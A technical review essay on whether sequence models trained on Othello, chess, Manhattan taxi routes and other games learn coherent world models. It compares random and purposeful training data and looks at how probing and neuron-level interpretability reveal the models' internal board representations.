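Vafa and colleagues also wanted a setting where people could see the model's mistakes on a map. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence gives the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as "N", "NE" and "E", followed by an end marker. A turn is legal if a street leaves the current intersection in that direction.

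They built three collections:

- **Shortest paths** join the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 by the shortest route.
- **Noisy shortest paths** use the same kind of endpoints, but the researchers added random delays to the streets and recomputed the routes for 50 different sets of delays.
- **Random walks** start at a random intersection and take random streets for between 3 and 100 steps. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

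Shortest paths are a fairly extreme case of purposeful sequences, because each pair of endpoints has only one route. The noisy paths vary the turns at each intersection somewhat, and the random walks vary them much more.

On ordinary tests, all three models did very well. Given a new origin and destination, they produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes really were the shortest. Nearly all of their top choices for the next turn were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time. The harder tests separated them:

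| Training routes | Training sequences | Model parameters | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 117 million | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.6 billion | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.6 billion | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly, but it often failed to treat the same state consistently. The compression score of 0.68 is probably too high. A separate check in the same paper, with the same threshold, gives 0.46, and another gives 0.50. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) ran the original test code on the released model and got 0.52. So even random walks produced a model that passed only about half of the compression tests. When Vafa and colleagues compared only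 the next turn instead of whole continuations, the same model scored 1.00, as the Connect-4 example would lead us to expect.

These scores also depend heavily on the threshold. With ε at 0.1, the random-walk model's compression fell to 0.16. With ε at one in 10,000, it scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall, not far from the true map. With ε at one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11, because almost everything then counted as allowed. Random walks clearly did best at every threshold except the last.

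Detours disrupted the models trained on efficient routes far more than the model trained on random walks. With random detours at 1% of turns, 67% of the shortest-path model's rides stayed valid. Rides in its training data average about 38 turns, so about a third of rides that long would contain a detour. About a third of the model's rides failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a ride invalid. With detours at 10% of turns, fewer than one ride in ten stayed valid for either the shortest-path or the noisy-path model, while essentially all of the random-walk model's rides did. With detours at 75% of turns, 80% of the random-walk model's rides stayed valid, or 66% if the detour was always the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

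### The reconstructed maps

To see what street map each model's routes implied, the researchers sampled one route from the model for each of 6,400 random pairs of intersections and drew a map from these routes. When a turn matched a real street, they drew that street. When the model made an impossible turn, they added a false street in that direction, choosing the one that made as much as possible of the remaining route valid. They limited the length of the false streets and the number that could leave an intersection.

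All three maps contained many streets that do not exist. Some had impossible orientations, such as a street labelled northwest that ran east, and some would have needed flyovers above other streets. The researchers also drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the random-walk model's error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real map, and that occasional errors did not explain the difference.

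That conclusion now looks too strong for the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the current intersection from the same network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. A probe could also predict where a legal turn would lead in 89.2% of cases, even from intersections left out of the probe's training. So the network seems to contain a good map, which it sometimes fails to use.

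The same measurements were much lower for the models trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy-path model, and their probe predicted where turns would lead in 23.5% and 12.2% of cases, respectively. The method used to identify intersections accounts for some of the difference. In the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the simpler averaging method behind the 12.7% figure. But the gap in predicting where streets lead is large and agrees with the results of the detour test.

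Random walks covered the streets well but included few long trips across the city, and most of the random-walk model's failures came in situations that random walks rarely produce. A random walk tends to stay near its starting point, so the origin and destination were typically 9 moves apart in the training data, compared with 32 in the routes used for the maps. States in which the model had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 left made up 0.1% of ordinary random walks and 5.4% of the test rides, but they accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn.

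This also explains much of the low compression score. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection, and the failures arose later, during the long continuations. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away. If the model had treated the two routes as ending at different places, it should have done badly on the near destinations as well.

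A high compression score can also be misleading. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model on random walks and measured a score of 0.40 early in training, when only 1.8% of its rides in the harder test avoided illegal turns. The model was consistent because it made the same mistakes after both histories.

Training methods matter as well as data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that one pass through the random walks was not enough for training to converge, so they trained a narrower network on the same collection for six passes. With ordinary next-move training, 85% of the network's rides stayed valid when random detours replaced 75% of its turns. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the figure rose to 95%. They reported compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71 for these two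 models, but Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.52 and 0.56 for the same models, so small differences in compression between papers probably mean little.

### What differed besides randomness

The advantage of random sequences may come from revealing more of the rules. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa says that random Othello games should show every possible move, "even the bad moves championship players wouldn’t make". This explanation fits the argument about narrow data, but neither study shows that it is the main cause.

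The random Othello collection had about 178 times as many training games as the championship collection, which had 112,000. This alone could explain much of the difference, because 112,000 games may be too few to learn Othello's rules from any source. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained networks on 20,000 games of each kind, and the networks trained on championship games made fewer illegal moves.

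The error rates of 5.17% and 0.01% are also hard to compare because Li and colleagues tested the championship model on championship games and the random-play model on random games. The rates come from different positions, so they do not show how either model would do on the other's games. The championship model was tested on the kind of games it was trained on, so its error rate on random games could well be higher than 5.17%.

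Vafa and colleagues used boards from random games to test both Othello models on compression and distinction. For the compression test, they simulated 1,000 games and kept the boards that appeared in at least two, most of which were probably early positions because random games soon diverge. They also used random walks to generate the histories for the Manhattan versions of these tests. A model trained on efficient routes would rarely have seen a taxi wander for 40 turns before heading to its destination. These tests fairly assess whether a model follows the rules everywhere, but they cannot show how much of the random models' advantage comes from having trained on similar sequences.

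The route models also differed in size. Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large network on each collection and kept whichever did better on held-out routes. They kept the small network for shortest paths and the large one for the other two collections. The shortest-path model therefore had about a fourteenth as many parameters as the random-walk model, and its training collection had about a fortieth as many tokens.

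The noisy-path and random-walk models are a better comparison because they had the same design and 1.6 billion parameters each. The noisy-path model trained on more tokens, making five passes through 1.7 billion (about 8.4 billion in total), while the random-walk model made one pass through 4.7 billion. The noisy-path model still did far worse on compression, distinction and detours, so neither model size nor the amount of training can explain the gap. The random walks contained about three times as many distinct sequences, which may have helped. Their starting points were also spread evenly across the city, and they took more varied turns at each intersection, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of position coverage and move variety.

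## Separating diversity from quantity

The usual explanation for the Othello and Manhattan results is coverage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that random play reaches "all corners of the state space", while championship games and sensible taxi routes stay within a small part of it. This is plausible, but the random collections were also much larger, and a larger collection covers more positions however the games are played. To separate diversity from size, experimenters have to compare collections of the same size or measure how quickly errors fall as one kind of collection grows.

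### Othello collections of equal size

Yuan and Søgaard did both with the two collections that Li and colleagues had assembled. They trained seven transformer designs on subsets of different sizes, then measured how often each model's top choice was illegal in held-out games of the same kind. These are the error rates for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when it started from random weights:

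| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 120,000 (all championship games) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| About 20 million (all random games) | – | Below 0.1% |

With 20,000 games each, the model trained on championship games made about a third fewer illegal moves than the one trained on random games. Training on the full championship collection even worked better than training on 2 million random games, about 17 times as many. Both results held for all seven model designs, whether they started from random weights or had already been trained on ordinary text.

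Li and colleagues reported error rates of 5.17% for the championship model and 0.01% for the random-play model. If they had used only 112,000 random games, the random-play model's error rate would probably have been between 13.6% and 26.8%, and the championship model would have looked better. On this measure, the random-play model did better because it was trained on more games.

But the measure mostly shows which games are easier to predict. Championship games repeat the same openings, so a small sample covers more of what the held-out games contain. Experts also agree on moves more often, which probably makes it easier for a model's top choice to be legal. If ten moves are legal in a position, each has a probability of 10% in random play, so a model that mistakenly gives an illegal square 11% will choose that square. If experts play one of the ten moves 40% of the time, the same mistake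 doesn't matter, because that move is still the model's top choice. A model trained on championship games can therefore have learned less about the rules and still choose legal moves more often.

So the equal-size results are consistent with the detour test, in which the championship model usually failed after a single unexpected move, but they don't explain its outcome. The random-play model in that test had trained on 20 million games, and none of these studies ran detours on a model trained on 112,000.

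In a harder test from the same study, where the models had to produce two moves in a row, the championship games had a smaller lead, at least for GPT-2. Its error rate was 28.1% after training on all the championship games and 29.0% after training on 2 million random ones. The other six designs, which also started from random weights, still did better with the championship games, by 4 to 12 percentage points.

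GPT-2's error rate on random games also fell unevenly, by about a quarter from 200,000 to 2 million games and more than a hundredfold from 2 million to 20 million. The compression argument about shortcuts predicts such a drop if the outflanking rule becomes worth learning only somewhere above 2 million random games. Results from only a few collection sizes can't confirm that this happened.

Some evidence from outside games suggests that the benefits of varied data appear late in training. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), small transformers had to recall facts in out-of-distribution sequences. They failed when the training contexts had varied very little. Moderate variety worked best at intermediate training lengths, and high variety worked best only after long training. An experimenter who stopped early could have concluded that high variety was harmful.

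### One million steps from different players

In *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2024) kept the amount of data constant and changed only the players who produced it. In their game, Harvest, two players pick apples in an orchard. Apples grow back faster near other apples, so greedy picking leaves fewer for both players. A recurrent network (an older kind of sequence model that carries a memory from step to step) learned to predict each player's next observation and reward.

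The players used three policies, or fixed ways of choosing actions. One policy was random, and the other two came from reinforcement learning. Smith and Wellman trained a network on each of the seven possible combinations of these policies, always with 1 million steps of play. They then tested every network on all 16 pairings of the three policies and a fourth one that none of the networks had trained on. The table gives the average loss for predicting what the players would see:

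| Policies in the training data | Average loss over 16 pairings |
|---|---|
| Random only | 3.63 |
| One trained policy only | 5.33 and 4.25 |
| Both trained policies | 3.76 |
| Random and one trained policy | 1.99 and 1.83 |
| All three | 1.45 |

With the same amount of data, training on games from three policies gave less than half the loss of training on games from any single policy. Part of this improvement is almost automatic, because the broader collections contained more of the 16 test pairings. One policy playing itself supplies 1 pairing, two policies supply 4, and three supply 9.

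The number of pairings can't explain why adding the random policy helped so much more than adding a second trained one, because the data contained 4 of the 16 pairings in both cases. The loss was under 2 with the random policy and 3.76 with the second trained one. The random policy probably reached situations that the trained policies avoided. Purely random data also did badly, so the gain came from combining random and trained play.

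The networks rank differently by accuracy, which is how often the top prediction is right. Accuracy was highest, at 0.83, for the network trained on both trained policies. Adding the random policy lowered it to 0.68, even though the loss fell. This can happen because the loss also depends on confidence, so a network that is usually right but extremely confident when it is wrong can have high accuracy and a high loss. Smith and Wellman attribute the lower accuracy to the random player's aimless behaviour, which filled the training data with irrelevant observations. Adding that player made no measurable difference to the loss for predicting rewards.

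The study's preprint, *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023), describes two separate requirements for training data. Let η_σ(s, a) be the probability that play under strategy σ reaches situation *s* and takes action *a* there. If σ is the strategy that produced the training data and σ* is the one used in the test, then the data should satisfy

- coverage: η_σ(s, a) > 0 wherever η_σ*(s, a) > 0
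- closeness: η_σ(s, a) ≈ η_σ*(s, a)

Data without coverage lacks some of the situations in the test. Even with coverage, data that isn't close to the test may contain those situations so rarely that unimportant ones dominate training. For example, random Othello games cover everything but are not close to championship games. A collection of championship games is close to a test made of other championship games, but it contains few of the positions that follow a random detour. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal when two collections are the same size.

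### Chess without checks

Another way to separate diversity from quantity is to remove one kind of situation and leave nearly everything else unchanged. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) does this with check, which comes up on about 7% of chess boards. In the paper's first experiments, the models still received every move as input but were not trained to predict most replies to check.

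Keeping only 10% of the replies to check as training targets delayed the models in learning to escape from check. They had to improve by a further 0.40 nats on the rest of chess before they reached the same level. When Marosi and Antal removed the same share of targets at random, there was no delay. The original delay therefore came from losing replies to check rather than from the small loss of training data.

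A model trained on no replies to check gave about 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for a model with normal training. It had apparently learned how the pieces move, but not that a player must get out of check, the one restriction missing from its training.

Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without checks, then tested them at the first check of ordinary games. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the move actually played highest in 65% to 68% of games, nearly as often as normal models (68% to 71%), so most of their ability to pick good replies carried over.

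The models' ability to tell legal replies from illegal ones carried over less well. The researchers tested them on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, but with a different move legal in each position. Depending on their size, the models ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 65% to 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for normal models. A model that ranked the moves the same way regardless of the board would have scored zero. The models had therefore learned something about check from the rest of chess, but much less than they would have from direct examples.

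### Twenty-four chess models

Balogh and Jelasity ran the largest comparison of random and purposeful games. They trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six game collections and four training objectives. A model is sound if it never picks an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. To test for soundness, they had each model play Black against an opponent that made only legal moves.

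Three of the collections contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three were Millionbase, with 500,000 high-quality games between people; Stockfish, with 8 million games between that program and others of varying strength; and Lichess, with 16 million games from a public online server. Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

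Two of the four training objectives were ordinary next-token prediction and the target described earlier, which spreads probability evenly over the legal options. The other two each added a board-reading probe to one of these and trained the probe and the model together.

They chose the opponent's moves in five ways:

- a random legal move
- the legal move that the model considered most likely
- the legal move that the model considered least likely, as in the harsher version of the detour test
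- the move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible
- the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply

Each game began with ten moves from the model's own training data. A model failed if it played an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. None of the 24 models was sound. The last kind of opponent was always the most effective, making the next-token model trained on 10 million random games fail 97.2% of the time. Choosing the least likely moves was usually about as effective as choosing at random, which suggests that the detour test that uses the least likely moves is not especially harsh.

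The table below covers only the models trained on next-token prediction, playing against random moves. The length is the average number of moves by both sides after the opening.

| Training games | Moves in collection | Failed games | Illegal move | Wrong ending | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 48 million | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 194 million | 85.4% | 29.8% | 35.6% | 92.9 |
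| Random, 10 million | 969 million | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 37 million | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65.4 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 642 million | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 51.8 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 1,138 million | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50.4 |

Quantity matters a great deal. In the first three rows, the games come from the same source, and the share of games with an illegal move falls from 60.9% to 9.3% as the collection becomes 20 times larger.

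The two collections of 500,000 games allow a comparison at equal size. On held-out games from their own sources, the two models played legal moves at almost the same rate, 96.3% for random games and 96.4% for Millionbase. Against random moves, the Millionbase model failed less often overall but played an illegal move in more games (72.4%, compared with 60.9%), even though its games were shorter. The random-play model's additional failures seem to come mostly from wrong endings. Random games were therefore somewhat better at equal size for keeping a model's moves legal in unfamiliar positions.

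The models trained on the even-spread target give a cleaner comparison because their target in a given position doesn't depend on the move the players chose. The collections therefore differ mainly in which positions they contain. Against random moves, the model trained on 500,000 random games played an illegal move in 76.2% of games, and the Millionbase model did so in 98.9%. For the largest collections, the figures were 6.2% for random games and 15.1% for Lichess. These last two models' games averaged almost exactly the same length, about 131 moves, and the Lichess collection contained slightly more moves.

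This is probably the best evidence in the study that coverage of positions has an effect of its own. On held-out games from their own sources, the models trained on human positions made fewer illegal moves than those trained on random positions, so the human collections were not simply worse. One caveat is that random opponents create the kind of positions that random collections contain. There was also only one model for each combination, so some of the difference could be chance.

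### Does the human-game model only look sound?

The total failure rates seem to show the opposite. With next-token training, the model trained on 10 million random games had a failure rate of 67.3%, while the model trained on 16 million human games had a rate of 10.7%. Balogh and Jelasity argue that the lower rate makes the human-game model look sounder than it is, because the model predicts good moves as well as legal ones, and good moves tend to keep the game in positions like those it trained on.

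They tested this by replacing the familiar openings with random ones. The failure rate against random moves rose to 49.5% after 60 random opening moves. Against the most effective opponent, it rose from about 38% to 86%. These increases strongly support the first part of their argument, that the model's low failure rate depended on familiar positions.

These results don't show that the human-game model is worse, since 49.5% is still below 67.3%. But the two figures come from different set-ups. The random-play model started after 10 moves from its own training data, while the human-game model started after 60 moves unlike anything in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity report the test with long random openings only for the Lichess models. Giving both models the same openings would be more informative.

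The 67.3% figure is also hard to interpret because Balogh and Jelasity explain only part of it. They report illegal moves in 9.3% of games and wrong endings in 16.4%, which leaves failures in about 42% of games unexplained. They don't comment on this gap, but a likely cause is that many of the models broke down once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games.

The unexplained share closely tracks game length, rising from 3.4% for the Lichess model, whose games averaged 50 moves, to about 75% for the even-spread models whose games averaged 131. Most of the random-play model's unexplained failures therefore probably happened after move 150, though this is inferred from the totals.

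A model that has learned to win will often checkmate a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake and rarely reaches move 150. Training on random games doesn't teach a model to aim for checkmate. Each model made about half the moves in its games, or roughly 25 per game for the Lichess model and 53 for the random-play model. Dividing the share of games with an illegal move by these numbers gives about 0.19% per move for Lichess and 0.17% for random play. This rough calculation leaves out the unexplained failures, but it suggests that the two models were about equally likely to play an illegal move on any given turn, and that most of the gap between 10.7% and 67.3% comes from something else.

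Game length may also explain some of the rise to 49.5%. After 60 opening moves, the Lichess model had only 90 moves left before the 150-move limit, instead of 140. If a random opening also made it harder to win quickly, more of its games would have passed that limit.

Failing at move 150 is little evidence about whether a model has learned how the pieces move, but it shows that what the model learned is tied to an irrelevant feature of the data. The failure also partly reflects the network's design. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the whole experiment with LLaMA, a newer design that encodes the order of tokens differently, and some of those models could still play legal moves after move 150. The main pattern was the same. Against random moves, the failure rate was 70.3% for models trained on 10 million random games and 22.9% for models trained on Lichess games.

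The Lichess model also concentrates its probability on far fewer moves. On held-out games, its uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to an even choice among 2.2 options, compared with 5.8 for the model trained on 10 million random games. As in the Othello example, when one move is much more probable than the rest, small errors in the other moves' probabilities are less likely to change the top choice.

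One way to check this is to let the models sample from their four most likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. The Lichess model's failure rate against random moves then rose from 10.7% to 24.6%, while the random-play model's rose only from 67.3% to 70.3%. The Lichess model's low failure rate therefore depended partly on always taking the most likely token, but most of the gap between the models remained, presumably because the Lichess model's games were still shorter.

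Less focused choices may also explain why the random-play model so often ended games wrongly. When probability is spread over many possible moves, the end-of-game token can rank first with only a modest probability. In held-out games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, the random-play model predicted the end at the right point and nowhere else 68.1% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the Lichess model, so it was not especially bad at recognising real endings.

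About 70% of the Lichess games stopped before the rules required it, usually because a player resigned after a blunder. These games could have taught the model to end games early, but that can't explain its low failure rate, because a wrong ending counts as a failure. Against random moves, the Lichess model ended only 2.4% of games wrongly. When the opponent played the moves that the model itself considered most likely, it ended 21.2% wrongly, and illegal moves accounted for only 3.0%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had overfitted to the early endings in its data. The model trained on the Stockfish collection, which has no early endings, also rarely failed against random moves, so early endings probably matter little here.

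Balogh and Jelasity seem right that the human-game model is reliable partly because of the positions its games reach. But the same reasoning applies to the random-play model, which looks worse than it is because its games are so long.

### The weak link between probes and moves

If a model fails because it loses track of the board, training it to represent the board better should help. Balogh and Jelasity's joint training made the board much easier to read. For the Lichess model, the share of squares the probe read correctly rose from 97.0% to nearly 100%. Its failure rate against random moves fell only from 10.7% to 7.5%, and the rate for the model trained on 10 million random games rose slightly, from 67.3% to 69.9%.

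They conclude that training with a probe has a negligible effect. That may be slightly too strong, because after 60 random opening moves the jointly trained Lichess model failed in 34.3% of games, compared with 49.5% for the ordinary one. But with only one model of each kind, it is hard to know whether the lower failure rate is a real benefit.

Reducing the probe's accuracy also did little to make the model play illegal moves. When the opponent chose moves to mislead the probe, the probe's accuracy fell, but the Lichess model failed in only about 6% of those games, less often than against random moves. In the jointly trained version, 2.3% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe predicted, compared with 19% in the ordinary version.

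Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the network's last layer. One is the change in activations that would most improve the next-token prediction, and the other is the change that would most improve the probe's reading. If the prediction depended on the same information as the probe, the two gradients should point in related directions. They were almost perpendicular in all 24 models, including the jointly trained ones.

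This is good evidence that the board the probe reads at the last layer has little influence on the move, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't use a board at all. By the last layer, a network may have already worked out which moves are legal, and the board may remain in the activations without being used again. Li and colleagues changed the Othello network's activations partway through its computation, and its predictions changed to match the altered board. The two results are compatible if a network uses the board in its earlier layers, a possibility that a probe on the last layer cannot test.

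## What the trained networks compute inside

Researchers have to examine a network's internal components to find out how it uses the board in its earlier layers. They have done this most thoroughly with the version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on 20 million random games. This version nearly always makes legal moves, even when an experimenter replaces half of its moves with random ones. It might do this with one compact algorithm, such as an outflanking procedure that works the same way everywhere on the board, or with many rules that each cover a few squares.

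A network with one procedure could learn it from the middle of the board and apply it in the corners, but a network with separate local rules needs training examples for each rule.

### A board of "mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form because their linear probes misclassified about a fifth of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels and trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as empty, "mine" (the colour of the player about to move) or "yours". At the best layer, accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 75.0% when the labels were black, white and empty.

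The labels matter because the players alternate. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so its colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. A linear probe does badly with black and white labels because a weighted sum cannot reverse the effect of one fact when the other changes. The new labels also suit the game, because the same rules then describe both players' legal moves.

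Part of this accuracy doesn't require tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a predictor that tracks where each player placed discs but ignores every flip gets about 80% of squares right with the new labels. The linear probe got 98.6% in the same test, so the network's activations must reflect the flips too. With black and white labels, the probe did slightly worse than that predictor.

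Nanda and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' test of editing the board inside the network, but with a simpler edit. The probe gives a direction in activation space for each label on each square. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. The average number of errors in the predicted moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as in the original test, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc instead. The predicted moves therefore closely follow the board inside the network.

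OthelloGPT also seems to contain only one such board representation. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe, which was no more accurate than chance.

The network's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final output step to each layer's activations to see what it would predict if it stopped there. In the second half of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most squares are full by then and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so the network may be able to predict moves from something simpler than the full board. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network combines more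 than one method.

### One neuron's rule

The network has only 8 layers, so it can't work out the board by updating it one move at a time over a game that can last 60 moves. It also can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because each layer can use only what the layers below it computed at earlier moves, and those layers haven't finished computing the earlier boards.

In 2024, researchers tried to reverse-engineer what the network does instead. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from that project, traces one small part of the computation. At the sixth move of one game, the probe could not classify the disc on C4 by owner after layer 0 (the first layer), but classified it as "yours" after layer 1.

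The case study splits the change into contributions from the parts of layer 1. Most of the change came from the layer's 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the activations, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the activations. A handful of neurons contributed the most, including neuron 421, which pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when active.

The move A4 was the main cause of neuron 421's activation, partly through a layer 0 neuron that responds to A4. This makes sense because a player who takes A4 often traps discs on the line through B4, C4 and D4. Those discs flip to that player's colour, and once the turn passes, they are "yours" from the other player's point of view.

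A move at A4 can also trap discs along other lines. In 13 of the 50 games in the case study, B4 or C4 did not end up as "yours". In six of these, one of the two squares was empty and neuron 421 stayed inactive. When B4 is empty, another neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421. In the other seven games, B4 or C4 was "mine", but neuron 421 fired anyway and pushed the probe's reading in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected this, and by layer 4 the probe read all of these squares correctly.

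The neuron's full rule is therefore to shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is only a heuristic, since it was wrong about B4 or C4 in 7 of the 44 games in which the neuron fired. The neuron also explained only 20–25% of the change at C4 in the original game, and two other neurons that respond to A4 pushed in the same direction.

Across many games, the probe's reading of a square often rises and falls from layer to layer before it settles. One would expect this if the network adds up many rules that are usually right, and later rules correct earlier ones. The group's best guess was that the network computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", but they could not rule out that it also contains a single succinct algorithm. The evidence for this part of the computation is fairly thin because the case study traces only one rule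 in detail.

### From the board to legal moves

There is much more evidence about how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. Any of 1,036 patterns can make a move legal, where each pattern is a combination of a square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. A corner, for example, has 18 patterns, because each of its three lines can hold one to six trapped discs.

The 2024 group looked for neurons that are active exactly when the board contains a pattern that makes one particular move legal. They scored each neuron by F1, which is 1 if the neuron fires in every such case and no others. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Neurons this accurate in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns, and a looser standard raised the figure to 90.6%.

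Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, but hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by about 15 points. The group suggested that the last-layer neurons lower the probability of some legal moves because random players choose all legal moves equally often, so the network has to even out its predictions. If so, this mechanism results from training on random play.

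Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron's activity. Each tree predicts the activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Removing such neurons made the network's predictions much less accurate, but replacing them with their trees kept the predictions accurate, so the trees seem to capture what these neurons contribute.

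They also tested whether the neurons for a pattern affect only that pattern. For each square, they switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes the move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but switching off the neurons supposedly responsible for a move usually did not reduce its probability this far. Singh and colleagues concluded that other mechanisms also contribute. They cite work by Jim Maar on circuits that carry flips from move to move and do not follow rules of this kind.

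The pattern rules are exact, so "heuristic" is a misleading word for them. For example, E3 is a legal move on any Othello board where E3 is empty, F3 is "yours" and G3 is "mine". A full set of 1,036 such rules covers every case of the outflanking rule. A network that applied all of them to a correct representation of the board would never make an illegal move, so a trained network's mistakes must come from missing or inaccurate rules or from errors in its board representation.

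### Can many local rules be an algorithm?

One reply to the 2024 analysis argues that Othello-GPT's rules would amount to an algorithm if a short description generated them all. A program that checks for legal moves may consist of a few nested loops, but when it runs, the processor performs a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, an observer could easily mistake them for unrelated rules. The argument draws an analogy with circuits, each of which handles inputs of only one size. Computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate all of them.

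This seems right for the pattern rules, which are very regular. It is less clear for the rules that compute the board, because nobody has shown that neuron 421 has a counterpart for every other edge square and line.

Even a perfectly regular set of rules could be hard to learn from narrow data. A programmer can cover every case with one loop, but in Othello-GPT different neurons handle different squares. The neurons for a corner probably have to learn mostly from games in which someone could play there. If a pattern rarely occurs at a particular square in training, the network might therefore have no neuron for it there, even if it handles the same pattern well elsewhere on the board.

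The random-play network's success with detours fits this account. Its training games must contain nearly all of the patterns many times, and it has 16,384 neurons across its 8 layers, far more than the number of patterns. Diverse data may have taught it enough overlapping rules to cover almost the whole game, rather than a unified algorithm. If so, robust behaviour is weak evidence that a network has learned a compact algorithm.

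Later work on the same network doesn't settle the question. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: moves onto occupied squares, moves that outflank nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. Separate local checks would produce these distinctions, but a single procedure could too.

Rules that only predict legal moves may also be of little use for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned several Othello networks on small sets of new problems whose answers depended on the board. The networks tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. When fine-tuned to output the board itself, networks often produced a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right moves. The researchers suggest that the networks recover just enough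 of the board to find the legal moves.

That conclusion may not apply fully to Othello-GPT. The networks in the new-problem tests made legal top predictions only about 90% of the time, so they had probably learned less about the game than Othello-GPT, where the probe misreads only about one square in every four boards. Still, a network won't necessarily use the board for a new task just because a probe can read it.

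### How a shallow network can skip steps

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, explain how a network can track a changing situation with fewer layers than steps. They study systems with a finite set of states Q, in which each input σ changes the state by a fixed rule:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

In Othello, the state is the board and the player to move, and the input is a move. A network with one layer per step could apply the transition function δ once in each layer. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it produces the same states with a depth that grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. Such a shortcut is correct on every sequence of length T, unlike the flawed shortcuts that narrow data encourages.

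The basic method is to combine inputs before applying them. Each input is a function from states to states, and two functions in a row make another function. A network can combine 64 inputs into 32 pairs, the pairs into 16 groups of four, and so on, so six rounds are enough for all 64. Some systems need even less depth:

| System | Sufficient depth |
|---|---|
| Any finite set of states | Proportional to log T |
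| "Solvable" systems, which break down into counters and simple memories | Independent of T, at most of order \|Q\|² log \|Q\| |
| Position on a line with a wall at each end | 2 |

Liu and colleagues proved that if the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no network of fixed depth and reasonable size works for all sequence lengths on systems that are not solvable.

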